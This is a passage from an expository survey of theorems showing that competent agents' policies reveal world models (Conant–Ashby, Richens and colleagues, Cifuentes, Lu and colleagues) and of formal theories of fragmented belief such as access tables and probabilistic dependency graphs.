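Another group of theorems starts from an agent's competence, rather than from its preferences as representation theorems do. They show that if an agent can achieve enough different goals in an environment, someone could reconstruct an accurate model of that environment just by giving the agent goals and watching its first moves. These theorems are the strongest mathematical reason to expect capable agents to have accurate world models, but they are less clearly a reason to expect each agent to have only one.

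### Every good regulator

The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, which respond to a system's state to control outcomes. They defined success as making outcomes as predictable as possible, and proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators follows a fixed rule, $r = h(s)$, where $s$ is the system's state and $r$ is the response.

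To prove the theorem, suppose the regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make outcomes more predictable, so this regulator is not among the best. In the best regulators, all responses to a given state therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest of these regulators always gives the same response to that state.

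This rule is a model only in a loose sense, because a regulator that does the same thing in every state also follows a fixed rule. In the discussion of John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, one commenter imagines a regulator that could fight litter in a city's streets with mixed success. If it does nothing, the streets are always full of litter, and because that outcome is perfectly predictable, the regulator counts as good. Another commenter replies that "good" only meant good at keeping outcomes regular. Conant and Ashby noted that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, although these are more complex than they need to be.

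In Wentworth's repair, the regulator has to store information about the system in memory before it receives one of a variety of tasks. If every difference in that information could change the best move in some task, the regulator has to keep all of it. The variety of tasks forces the regulator to have a model, as it does for agents in the newer theorems.

### Goals built from steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result about a *controlled Markov process*, an environment with finite sets of states and actions and a transition function, but no rewards. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities never change.

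The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or to take a particular action in one of them, now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues build longer goals by putting these simple goals in sequence, and also allow goals that offer a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

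The theorem assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic and has a *failure rate* of at most $\delta$ for every goal $g$ of depth $n$ or less:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi, g) \;\geq\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi', g)$$

The failure rate $\delta$ is relative to the best possible policy. If that policy achieves a goal only half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time.

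Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent's preferences are complete or transitive. They also point out that a theorem like Savage's might assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random, and these would reveal nothing about the agent's surroundings.

### A question the agent answers by acting

Suppose a robot works near a sticky drawer that opens 70 per cent of the time when the robot pulls the handle. A researcher who doesn't know this figure can find it by giving the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

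- press a green button, then pull the handle ten times, with the drawer opening at most $k$ times
- press a red button, then pull the handle ten times, with the drawer opening more than $k$ times

Between pulls, the robot has to close the drawer and return to it. It can always do so eventually, and there is no time limit, so its chance of success depends only on which button it presses and on the probability $P$ that a pull opens the drawer. If $X$ is the number of times the drawer opens, the green option succeeds with probability

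$$\Pr(X \leq k) = \sum_{r=0}^{k} \binom{10}{r} P^r (1-P)^{10-r}$$

For $P = 0.7$, this is 35 per cent when $k = 6$ and 62 per cent when $k = 7$. A perfect robot therefore presses red for every $k$ up to 6 and green from 7 onwards. The researcher sees the switch at 7 out of 10 and estimates that $P$ is 0.7. The buttons can be any two actions, and the researcher doesn't need to look inside the robot.

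An imperfect robot may choose the worse option when the two have similar chances of success. With failure rate $\delta$, it can press green only if green's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$, and the same limit applies to red. For $\delta = 0.1$ the limit is 47 per cent, so the robot still has to switch at 7. For $\delta = 0.5$ the limit is 33 per cent, and the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8. With more trials, the proportion of successful pulls falls within a narrower range around 0.7, so the switch point, as a proportion of the trials, must also fall within a narrower range.

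Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function. Each trial adds two steps to the goal, one for returning and pulling and one for the result. The button adds one step in total, so a question with 50 trials has a depth of 101.

### How accurate the recovered model is

For an agent with failure rate $\delta$ on goals up to depth $n$, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ of any transition probability $P$ satisfies

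$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When $P = 0.5$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075. This bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles deeper goals, and more of one can make up for less of the other. The same bound would hold for an agent with only 1 per cent of the best possible success rate if it kept up that rate to a depth of about 9,000. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

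The guarantee is weak for rare events. If $P$ is one in a thousand, the limit on the error at the same depth and failure rate is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. Even for a perfect agent, the method would give an estimate of zero, because the event usually doesn't occur in 50 trials. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited horizon need only learn the more common transitions. Such an agent could meet the theorem's standard with a model that leaves out an unlikely disaster.

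The researchers tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents with 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. With questions up to depth 50, the average error was still only 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's behaviour when the agent has one, but not that an agent trained without an explicit model will acquire one.

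### Goals one step away

The bound gives no information for goals of depth 1, where $n - 1$ is zero. Richens and colleagues' second theorem shows that a better proof would not change this. It covers *myopic* goals, in which the agent must reach a desired state immediately after its first action. An agent can be perfect at all such goals without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

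Suppose a gate has two buttons. An agent that always presses the left one is behaving optimally whether both buttons open the gate 90 per cent of the time or both open it 10 per cent of the time, so nobody could tell from its choices how often the buttons work. An agent with immediate goals has to know only which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

Such an agent may still have a world model, but its success doesn't prove that it does. With longer goals, the agent has to compare different numbers of successes over many attempts, so it must distinguish a button that works 90 per cent of the time from one that works 10 per cent of the time, even if it has no better button to press.

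### Random choices and hidden states

Many trained agents choose actions at random to some extent, and few see the whole state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to both cases. For a randomised agent, the researcher looks at how likely it is to press each button and finds the point where green overtakes red. With $n$ trials, which means a depth of $2n + 1$, the error is at most

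$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

This requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would pick the better one half the time, so it would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing. At $P = 0.5$, a depth of 101 and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes suggests that randomising lets an agent avoid learning exactly which strategy is best.

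The same bound holds when the agent's observations are unreliable or incomplete, and even when every state looks the same to it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent can press a button and then wander at random. Eventually it will happen to be at the drawer and pull the handle, which counts as a trial whether or not the agent notices. Moving at random is as good as any other method because there is no penalty for taking a long time. The agent only has to know which result is more likely.

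The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states, which the agent may never see. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about observations and every state looked the same, an agent could perform perfectly without knowing any transition probabilities. The extension therefore supports few conclusions about agents that learn from incomplete observations and pursue goals about what they can observe. Cifuentes also suspects that penalising slow agents could make the theorem false.

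Cifuentes also simplified the questions. The original ones allow the successes to come in any order, so 50 trials cover $2^{50}$ possible sequences. He has the agent choose between just two sequences, $r$ successes in a row and $m$ failures in a row, which have probabilities $P^r$ and $(1-P)^m$. Suppose $P$ is 0.2. An agent offered one success or seven failures should choose the failures, because $0.8^7$ is about 0.21. With eight failures it should choose the success, because $0.8^8$ is about 0.17. These two choices place $P$ between about 0.19 and 0.20. For deterministic agents, the error shrinks roughly as $(\log n)/n$, so a model can be recovered from a much less competent agent.

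### Competence in pieces

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent is equally competent everywhere. They prove this for deterministic agents that choose each action based only on the current state and goal, and that do worse than the best possible policy at some goal. For any failure rate below 100 per cent, such an agent exceeds that rate at some goal.

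The proof repeats a goal that the agent achieves less reliably than the best policy does. Suppose the agent's chance of success is 1 per cent lower than the best policy's. If the new goal is to achieve the original one $N$ times, returning to the starting point each time, the agent's chance of success is at most $0.99^N$ times the best policy's. This factor falls below a half after 69 repetitions and below a tenth after 230.

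The restriction to agents without memory matters because some tasks require memory. A robot walking down a corridor and back must go in opposite directions from the same spot, which it can't do without remembering whether it has reached the end. Richens and colleagues allow agents to use their whole history. The proof also assumes that the agent tackles each repetition as it would tackle the goal on its own, although an agent could change its approach when given the longer goal.

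Even so, a similar problem would affect many agents with memory, because small errors add up over long tasks. Researchers may therefore not be able to make the recovered model as accurate as they like by increasing the depth. The theorem of Richens and colleagues still holds, since it assumes a limit on the failure rate only up to some fixed depth. If an agent lost 1 per cent of its relative success with every trial, the general bound would be tightest at about 100 trials. It would still allow an error of 0.083 at $P = 0.5$, and longer goals would loosen it.

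### Certifying one transition

Lu and colleagues therefore ask where an agent is competent instead of assuming that it is competent everywhere. They use goals that isolate a single transition, meaning that the best possible chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. For example, pulling the drawer handle ten times isolates a single transition, but fetching a key and then opening a door does not, because success depends on both steps.

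Their questions also differ slightly from the earlier ones. The agent chooses between *exactly* $r$ successes and *exactly* $r + 1$ successes in $n$ trials. The ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{\Pr(X = r+1)}{\Pr(X = r)} = \frac{n-r}{r+1}\cdot\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The two results are equally likely when $P = (r+1)/(n+1)$, so each question amounts to asking whether $P$ is above or below that value. With ten trials, the dividing values are elevenths. A perfect robot that knows the drawer opens 70 per cent of the time will place $P$ between 7/11 and 8/11, and the method takes the midpoint, 0.68. For failure rates below one half, Lu and colleagues prove that

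$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\leq\; \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

With $P = 0.5$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this formula gives a limit of about 0.037, half the 0.075 from Richens and colleagues' formula. This overstates the improvement, because $n$ counts trials in the proof of the new formula but steps in Richens and colleagues'. A goal of depth 101 has only 50 trials, for which the new limit is 0.044.

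The advantage also disappears for very deep goals, because the second term does not shrink as $n$ grows. Neighbouring results such as 500 and 501 successes are almost equally likely, so an agent that can fall 10 per cent short may choose either. This leaves the odds, $P/(1-P)$, uncertain by about a tenth however many trials there are. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limits are:

| Goal depth | Richens and colleagues | Cifuentes, randomised agents | Lu and colleagues |
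|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.121 | 0.044 |
| 401 | 0.037 | 0.053 | 0.034 |
| 2,001 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.032 |

The new bound is therefore most useful for agents that are very reliable over moderate distances.

The certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input. It computes the range of probabilities that fit the agent's choices, and certifies the transition if the true value lies in that range. Lu and colleagues suggest getting the true value from a simulator or recorded data. The algorithm can therefore show which parts of a known environment an agent understands, but can't reveal how an unknown environment works. It also checks only the agent's first moves, so a robot that pressed the right button and then got lost on the way to the drawer would still pass.

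In tests on agents with 4,000 steps of random experience in a 20-state environment, about 29 per cent of the sampled transitions passed with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 100$, but only 7 per cent passed with $\delta = 0.01$. In a 625-state maze, the researchers put a key and a door at transitions that had passed, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when told to write on the paper.

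Lu and colleagues draw no conclusion about the agent's beliefs where certification fails, because the agent might have a wrong model or be planning badly with a good one. But they show that any model in which a failing agent would count as competent must differ from the true one. A researcher who assumed the agent was competent and looked for a world in which its choices made sense would therefore find the wrong world.

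### Recoverable and stored models

Here, the claim that general agents "contain" world models means only that the transition function can be calculated from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues state that this does not show that the agent uses such a model, for example to plan. Similarly, the length of the lunar month can be worked out from a tide table, but the table need not list it, and people can use the table without knowing about the moon.

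The proof could even apply to an agent that looks up its answers. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has at most 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transitions. At a depth of 101, the researcher asks up to 50 questions about each. The researcher could therefore recover an accurate model from a list of 100,000 button presses, with directions for getting from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues state the theorem for agents that are competent at all goals up to some depth, but the proof uses only this small selection of them.

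As Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical agent could store a list with a separate answer for each. An agent of realistic size would have to calculate its answers from something more compact, and a transition function is an obvious candidate. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the limits of memory and isn't part of any of the theorems.

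For a neural network, the theorem implies that the information is somewhere in its internal activity, since that activity determines the policy. This supports using probes to search for world models, but it doesn't show what form the models take. In discussing his repair, Wentworth distinguishes a regulator that mirrors the structure of a system from one that merely has the right inputs and outputs, and says the first interests him more. The theorems about goals concern only inputs and outputs.

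An agent may also know more than its policy reveals. If it has an accurate model but makes planning mistakes, it may fail too often for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues accept that a probe might still find the model. TaxiGPT seems to be an example, since its internal map was much better than the one Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes.

### Whether a patchwork would pass

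Each transition has its own set of questions, and the proof does not require the answers to come from a common source, so the theorem allows for an agent whose skills were learned separately. Such an agent could have a separate module for every transition, each trained on its own and unable to communicate with the others. If every module chose the right button and the agent could find its way around, a researcher would still recover an accurate transition function.

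The theorem does limit how much the patches can disagree. Suppose the robot uses one set of beliefs when it starts from the workbench and another when it starts from the door. If it is competent from both places, both sets must be close to the truth, and therefore close to each other. At a depth of 101 with $\delta = 0.1$, the probabilities recovered from the two places could differ by at most about 0.15. An agent whose fragments disagreed as much as the commuter's 70 and 40 per cent could not be this competent in both places.

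The estimated probabilities can still be slightly inconsistent. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes, each with a probability of one third. The researcher estimates each probability separately, with an error of up to 0.07, so the guarantee alone allows the estimates to add up to anything from 0.79 to 1.21. Greater competence makes the estimates more consistent only because it brings them closer to the true probabilities.

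Factored models can also meet the bound, but only if the dependencies they ignore matter little. Suppose an action always resets the two switches so that they are on together 40 per cent of the time. A model that treated the switches as independent would put the probability that both are on at 25 per cent. This error of 0.15 is about twice what the bound allows at a depth of 101, so an agent that relied on this model could not have a failure rate of 0.1.

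These limits apply only to the beliefs that guide the agent's pursuit of the tested goals. An agent like Stalnaker's chess player could pass every test of its play and still give terrible advice, because the theorems do not cover what it says.

### What the proofs take for granted

The requirement that the agent can always return to any state rules out many ordinary situations. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner stays there for the rest of the level, so an agent can't try the same push 50 times. Nor can it repeat an action that destroys it or uses up something irreplaceable. A theorem based on repeated trials therefore gives no guarantee about an agent's knowledge of irreversible mistakes, which may be the knowledge that matters most for safety.

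The theorem also assumes that the environment's dynamics stay the same, so it covers new goals but not changes to the environment. For example, an agent can perfectly predict two gauges that always move together without knowing whether one causes the other to move, and the difference matters only if somebody disconnects them. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one.

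Finally, the proofs assume a fixed set of states, which the researcher uses to state the goals and describe the recovered model. The agent may divide the world up differently, or in several ways at once. The result still holds as long as the agent succeeds at the goals, because the theorem recovers the environment's true dynamics.

The assumption of a single model matters more in a variant that Richens and colleagues propose for recovering an agent's own beliefs, including mistaken ones. They assume that the agent nearly always acts well according to some model $\mathcal{M}$, and the same questions then recover $\mathcal{M}$ instead of the true transition function. This presupposes that the agent has a single model. If different questions activated different fragments, the method would combine transitions from several fragments into a model that the agent had never used.

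## Formal theories of agents with several belief states

Most of the theorems about preferences, betting and competence tell us little about an agent that uses different models for different choices. Two kinds of formal theory deal with such agents directly. Philosophers have given the agent several credence functions and specified when each one guides its choices. Computer scientists have instead kept conflicting beliefs in one structure and measured how much they conflict.

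### Remembering a name in only one direction

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who seldom sees his neighbour, Beatrice Ogden. When someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack says at once that she lives in apartment 23-H, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with her name. They compare this to two telephone directories with the same entries, one sorted by name and the other by number. Someone who wants to find the name for a number needs the second.

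Sometimes information is available for one action but not for another. Elga and Rayo mention a patient with a visual disorder who could neither describe the angle of a slot nor hold a card at that angle, but turned the card correctly when posting it through the slot. Cyclists usually begin a right turn by steering briefly to the left, yet most say the opposite when explaining how to ride.

As with Lucille and the name "Gretl", a single belief would explain only one of Jack's answers. Even if he has no belief until someone asks, and forms one on the spot, he must already have a memory that one question brings back and the other doesn't. Elga and Rayo conclude that any adequate description has to specify which information is available for which purpose.

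### Why one credence function is not enough

Elga and Rayo's main argument for using several credence functions, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), comes from logic. In their example, the villain Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson learns that the answer is on a note beside him. He should obviously look at it. But standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it treats Watson as already certain of the answer, with nothing to gain from looking.

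Dropping the laws of probability would allow Watson to be ignorant, but it would also allow him to think "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny". A better theory would make him respect obvious entailments like this one without making him respect difficult ones. A credence function $q$ respects the entailment from $A$ to $B$ if $q(A) \leq q(B)$. The trouble is that a long proof can consist entirely of obvious steps. If $q$ respects each of them, then

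$$q(A_1) \leq q(A_2) \leq \cdots \leq q(A_n)$$

and so $q(A_1) \leq q(A_n)$, however hard it is to see that the first line entails the last. No single credence function can respect all the obvious entailments and only those.

Inconsistent credences also make it unclear how an agent should choose. Suppose someone can press a piano key with "the second finger from the left", which is also "the fourth finger from the right". If the two descriptions have different probabilities, the same movement can have two expected utilities. Elga and Rayo don't think this problem is insoluble, and they mention a rival approach that keeps one credence function and restricts how it changes over time.

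### Access tables

Their own solution is an *access table*. Each row pairs a type of situation, called a choice condition, with a credence function that obeys all the laws of probability. The *fragmented choice rule* tells an agent in condition $c$ to maximise expected utility according to that row's credence function, $P_c$:

$$EU_c(A) = \sum_i P_c(S_i)\,U(O_i)$$

An agent whose table has only one row is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility.

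The commuter who gives rain a 70 per cent chance at work and a 40 per cent chance at home has a two-row table. Suppose that carrying an umbrella tomorrow has a utility of −1, getting wet has −2, and staying dry without an umbrella has 0:

| Choice condition | Credence in rain | Expected utility with umbrella | Expected utility without | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At work | 0.7 | −1 | −1.4 | Pack it |
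| At home | 0.4 | −1 | −0.8 | Leave it |

The commuter puts the umbrella in a bag at the office and takes it out again at home. Both choices are rational under the rule. Taking either of the two bets that together guarantee the commuter a loss would also be rational, because the rule applies to each choice separately.

Values can be fragmented as well. Elga and Rayo suggest giving each row its own utility function $U_c$ alongside its credence function. Suppose a second commuter always gives rain a 50 per cent chance, but assigns getting wet a utility of −2.8 at work and −1.6 at home. Going without an umbrella then has an expected utility of −1.4 at work and −0.8 at home, as it did for the first commuter, so the two make the same choices.

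An observer could tell the two commuters apart by offering a small bet on rain. For a ticket worth 1 if it rains, the first commuter would pay up to 0.70 at work and 0.40 at home, while the second would pay up to 0.50 in both places. This works only if money is worth the same to each commuter in both places. Without money or another prize whose value stays the same, the observer could not tell fragmented beliefs from fragmented values.

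A row's credences can also differ from the agent's beliefs. Someone may fail to complete the word "_ _ _ _ MT" despite knowing how to spell "dreamt". To predict this failure, the row for working on the puzzle has to give a high probability to "dreamt" not being an English word with that spelling, which the solver doesn't believe. Elga and Rayo reply that beliefs belong to the table as a whole, and that we should ascribe a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that normally goes with it.

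### Thinking as a choice

Elga and Rayo use the table to require logical competence without perfect logical knowledge. In each condition, the agent must understand how "and", "or" and "not" apply to the sentences it is attending to. An agent attending to both "it is sunny" and "it is windy" must combine them correctly, but it can be wrong about a complicated sentence whose parts it hasn't considered. In this theory, such an agent lacks information about language, namely whether a certain string of symbols expresses a truth.

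For example, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where $S$ is "it is sunny" and $W$ is "it is windy":

$$((S \land \neg W) \lor S) \land (\neg(W \land S) \land ((S \land W) \lor W))$$

The first part amounts to $S$ and the last to $W$, while the middle part denies that both are true, so the sentence is a contradiction. Suppose Watson doesn't see this and gives the sentence a 30 per cent chance of being true. Betting at once has an expected value of 0.3 × £100 − £5 = £25. If he expects that some thought would show whether the sentence is true, he can plan to bet only if it is, which has an expected value of 0.3 × £95 = £28.50. Thinking first is therefore worth up to £3.50 of effort to him.

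Whenever Watson attends to another part of the sentence, every row of his table updates on what he has noticed. By the end, every row gives the sentence a probability of zero, and he declines the bet. The theory treats each decision about what to think about next as an ordinary choice. But deciding whether to think can itself take thought, and Elga and Rayo leave this regress unresolved.

They call the model a toy, but its requirements are still strict. A card player attending to "it's an ace" and "it's a heart" might correctly assign them probabilities of 4/52 and 13/52, and assign 1/52 to the ace of hearts. The model then requires the player to assign exactly 16/52 to "it's an ace or a heart", which many sensible players would not manage without a calculation.

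This kind of thinking spreads only logical information from row to row. If the commuter worked through Moriarty's sentence, both rows would record that it is a contradiction, but they would still contain conflicting beliefs about the rain.

### Are fragments anything more than a description?

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that fragments do not correspond to anything in the mind. Psychologists divide memory into systems, such as separate ones for animals and tools, but a cue can bring back one memory from a system without the others. Someone might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they are not arachnids, and that every eight-legged creature is an arachnid. Seeing an octopus might bring some of these beliefs to mind and seeing a spider others, even if one memory system stores them all. The fragments would then not match the memory systems that psychologists have found.

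Norby also doubts that fragments explain behaviour. A theory of fragments might include the law that people act as if a belief is true whenever the fragment containing it is active. But if "active" only means that the fragment is guiding behaviour, the law just means that people act as if something is true when they act as if it is true. If psychologists discover what brings each belief to mind, they can use those discoveries to predict behaviour, and talk of fragments will add nothing.

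It is also not enough to say that believers act on their beliefs in *some* circumstances, because someone may go along with talk of "the man with the gold tooth" to keep a conversation moving while knowing that the tooth isn't gold. A language model playing a role raises the same problem, since it may write as though a claim were true throughout a story and deny it elsewhere.

Elga and Rayo answer the first objection by saying that access tables, like ordinary credence functions, describe what an agent is disposed to do without specifying the mechanism, so two creatures with very different brains could have the same table. The choice conditions must be fine enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. If they are too fine, the table becomes a trivial list of separate dispositions, a worry Elga and Rayo credit to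 Norby among others.

This makes the theory testable in favourable cases. Two bets are enough to fill in the commuter's credences about rain, and the table then predicts choices about umbrellas, picnics and laundry. If every new choice required a new row, the theory would explain nothing about the commuter. But Elga and Rayo give no formula for how much accuracy an extra row must add. They also leave open whether there is a fact about which table is correct or only about which is most useful. Appealing to systematic description also doesn't distinguish belief from pretence, because an actor's part can be systematic too.

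### The student who has learned the rule

*Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) argues that the theory fails even at its original task of allowing for logical ignorance. Suppose a logic student knows some premises and the general rule that whenever "A" and "if A, then B" are true, "B" is true. Suppose all this information is in one row. Every possibility the row leaves open makes the premises true and obeys the rule, so it also makes the first conclusion true. The rule then applies to that conclusion, and so on to the end of the proof, so the row gives the final conclusion a probability of 1 however long the proof is. Even two premises and a few simple rules can lead to conclusions that no student would recognise.

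The premises and the rule could be in different rows, but with that much fragmentation, nothing guarantees that the student will make even the simplest inference. Elga and Rayo introduced their theory partly to ensure that agents can make such simple inferences. They could instead say that each row contains only applications of the rule to the particular sentences under consideration. Bjerring and Tang find this implausible because first-year students do learn rules in general form.

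Another reply is that a row has to respect an entailment only if the student is attending to the conclusion. Bjerring and Tang answer that it is hard to see why someone attending to two sentences would miss a slightly longer sentence made from them. This answer seems weak, because many small additions eventually produce a sentence too long for anyone to keep in mind. But the reply still fails if the row already contains the general rule, because the laws of probability then force the conclusion whether or not the student attends to it.

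Bjerring and Tang's objection shows that Elga and Rayo's model has no good way to represent someone who knows a general rule but applies it imperfectly. It doesn't show that the model is inconsistent. Elga and Rayo prove that their requirement amounts to consistency among the sentences under consideration, which falls well short of knowing all of logic. But each row still represents an ideal reasoner, so the theory moves the idealisation from the whole agent to its parts. That matters a great deal for modelling mathematicians, but much less for modelling the commuter, whose rows conflict about the weather.

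### Fragments as stored files

In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) propose, as a claim about psychology, that people store beliefs in separate files that can be opened independently. A contradiction within a file triggers a revision, but a contradiction between files need not. Several files may contain copies of the same belief, and people usually revise one file at a time, so the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to change. This would explain why people are so reluctant to give up the idea that they are good or clever.

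In one experiment, participants read messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that the room where the fire started contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and the next said that it did not. Ninety per cent of those who saw the correction still mentioned these materials when they answered questions about the fire, although nearly all remembered the correction when asked. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who cite the experiment, suggest that the claim and its correction were stored in different files, and that questions about causes opened the file containing the claim.

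They also propose rules for when files open. A new place usually starts a new file, labelled with the place, and returning there reopens it. In a memory experiment, participants learned a list of objects and later a second list. Before learning the second list, some returned to the original room and recalled the earlier session. This group later wrongly placed many objects from the second list in the first, but did not place objects from the first list in the second. Participants who had no reminder and learned the second list in another room made fewer errors, equally in both directions. The reminder may have reopened the first file, so that the new objects were stored in it.

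Rules like these partly answer Norby, because they predict which beliefs will be active without waiting to see how the person behaves. The rules are a hypothesis, however, and much of the evidence concerns access to beliefs rather than how people store them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between two separate stores and one store that a person can search only in part. Norby could accept most of the experimental results and explain them by cues.

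Some of the evidence doesn't require fragments. When people guessed twice what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, the average of their two guesses was typically better than either guess, especially if they made the guesses three weeks apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the guesses came from different files. But one uncertain belief could produce the same result if people's answers vary at random around it, because averaging two guesses with independent errors of the same size halves the variance of the error.

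### When local models can be joined

Even fragments that agree about everything they share may not fit into one model. In the earlier example, an agent is certain that exactly one person in each pair among Ann, Bob and Cal is at home. Suppose each of these three beliefs is a probability distribution over whether two people are at home, in which each person has a 50 per cent chance of being the one at home. Any two of these distributions share one person, and they agree because both give that person a 50 per cent chance of being at home. But no joint distribution over all three people fits, because some pair must be either both at home or both out.

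Asking whether a set of overlapping distributions can come from one joint distribution is known as the *marginal problem*. In this example, the answer depends on how strong the beliefs are. At most two of the three pairs can differ at once, so any joint distribution must satisfy

$$P(A \neq B) + P(B \neq C) + P(A \neq C) \leq 2$$

If the agent gives each pair the same probability of differing, its beliefs can be consistent only if that probability is at most two-thirds.

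The problem disappears if the agent has no belief about Ann and Cal as a pair. The other two distributions can always be joined:

$$P(a,b,c) = \frac{P(a,b)\,P(b,c)}{P(b)}$$

This formula treats Ann and Cal as independent once Bob's whereabouts are known. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson, Halpern and De Sa, 2023) uses the general version, which multiplies the distributions for all the groups of variables and divides by those for the overlaps between neighbouring groups to give a joint distribution. It applies when the groups form a tree, neighbouring groups agree about the variables they share, and any variable in two groups is also in every group on the path between them.

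If pairs of variables form a loop, agreement on the overlaps does not guarantee a joint distribution. Suppose every variable is equally likely to be on or off, and each neighbouring pair in the loop always matches, except for one pair that always differs. The pairs agree on every overlap, but no joint distribution exists, because the matches around the rest of the loop would force the last pair to match too. The mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev proved in 1962 that, for groups of any size, distributions that agree on their overlaps are certain to have a joint distribution only if the groups can form a tree of the kind just described.

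Lewis's beliefs about Princeton formed a loop of this kind, with one belief relating the street to the compass, another relating the compass to the railway, and a third relating the railway to the street. The parts of a factored model, by contrast, share no variables, so multiplying them always gives a joint distribution, even if it is inaccurate. The commuter's two rows fail at an earlier stage because both include rain but give it different probabilities.

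### Storing a conflict and measuring it

Most probabilistic models cannot represent inconsistent beliefs. A Bayesian network, for example, is a diagram of variables and their dependencies that always represents one joint distribution. Richardson and Halpern (2021), in *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, introduced a diagram that can represent conflicting beliefs. Each variable is a node, and each arrow carries a belief about the probabilities of one variable given another. The beliefs on different arrows may conflict, even if the arrows connect the same two variables. Each arrow also has a weight, $\beta$, for how much confidence its belief deserves.

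In one example, a visitor to a strange district is 95 per cent sure that guns are illegal there and 10 per cent sure that "floomps" are. The visitor then concludes that "floomp" is probably another word for gun, and is 92 per cent sure that the law treats the two alike. The beliefs about floomps now imply a probability of only 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.164 that guns are illegal. With a Bayesian network, the visitor would have to give up or change one of these beliefs immediately, whereas a dependency graph lets the visitor add an arrow and remove it after looking up the law.

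To measure the conflict, Richardson and Halpern compare the beliefs with a possible joint distribution $\mu$. For each arrow $a$ from $X$ to $Y$ carrying the belief $p_a$, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ to measure the cost of relying on that belief when $\mu$ is true. They then add these up:

$$\text{Inc}(\mu) = \sum_a \beta_a\, D\big(\mu(X,Y)\,\|\,\mu(X)\,p_a(Y \mid X)\big)$$

The inconsistency of the graph is the lowest total that any $\mu$ can achieve. It is zero if some joint distribution fits every belief.

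Suppose the agent thinks that each pair among Ann, Bob and Cal differs with probability 0.9, and gives each belief a weight of 1. The best joint distribution gives equal probability to the six cases in which the three are not all in or all out. Each pair then differs two-thirds of the time, the highest figure that all three can reach together. The conflict for each pair is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\frac{2/3}{0.9} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\frac{1/3}{0.1} \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

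or about 0.87 bits in total. The conflict per pair would be only 0.07 bits if the probabilities were 0.8, but 1.31 bits if they were 0.99. If the agent were certain that every pair differs, the conflict would be infinite.

The same measure applies to the commuter's beliefs about rain. With equal weights, the distribution that best fits 0.7 and 0.4 gives rain a probability of about 0.56, and the remaining conflict is 0.14 bits. If the belief held at work has twice the weight of the other, that probability rises to about 0.61. But the graph doesn't record where the commuter uses each belief, so on its own it can't predict what the commuter does with the umbrella. An access table can predict that, but it doesn't measure how far apart the beliefs in its rows are.

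### Why the measure is hard to compute

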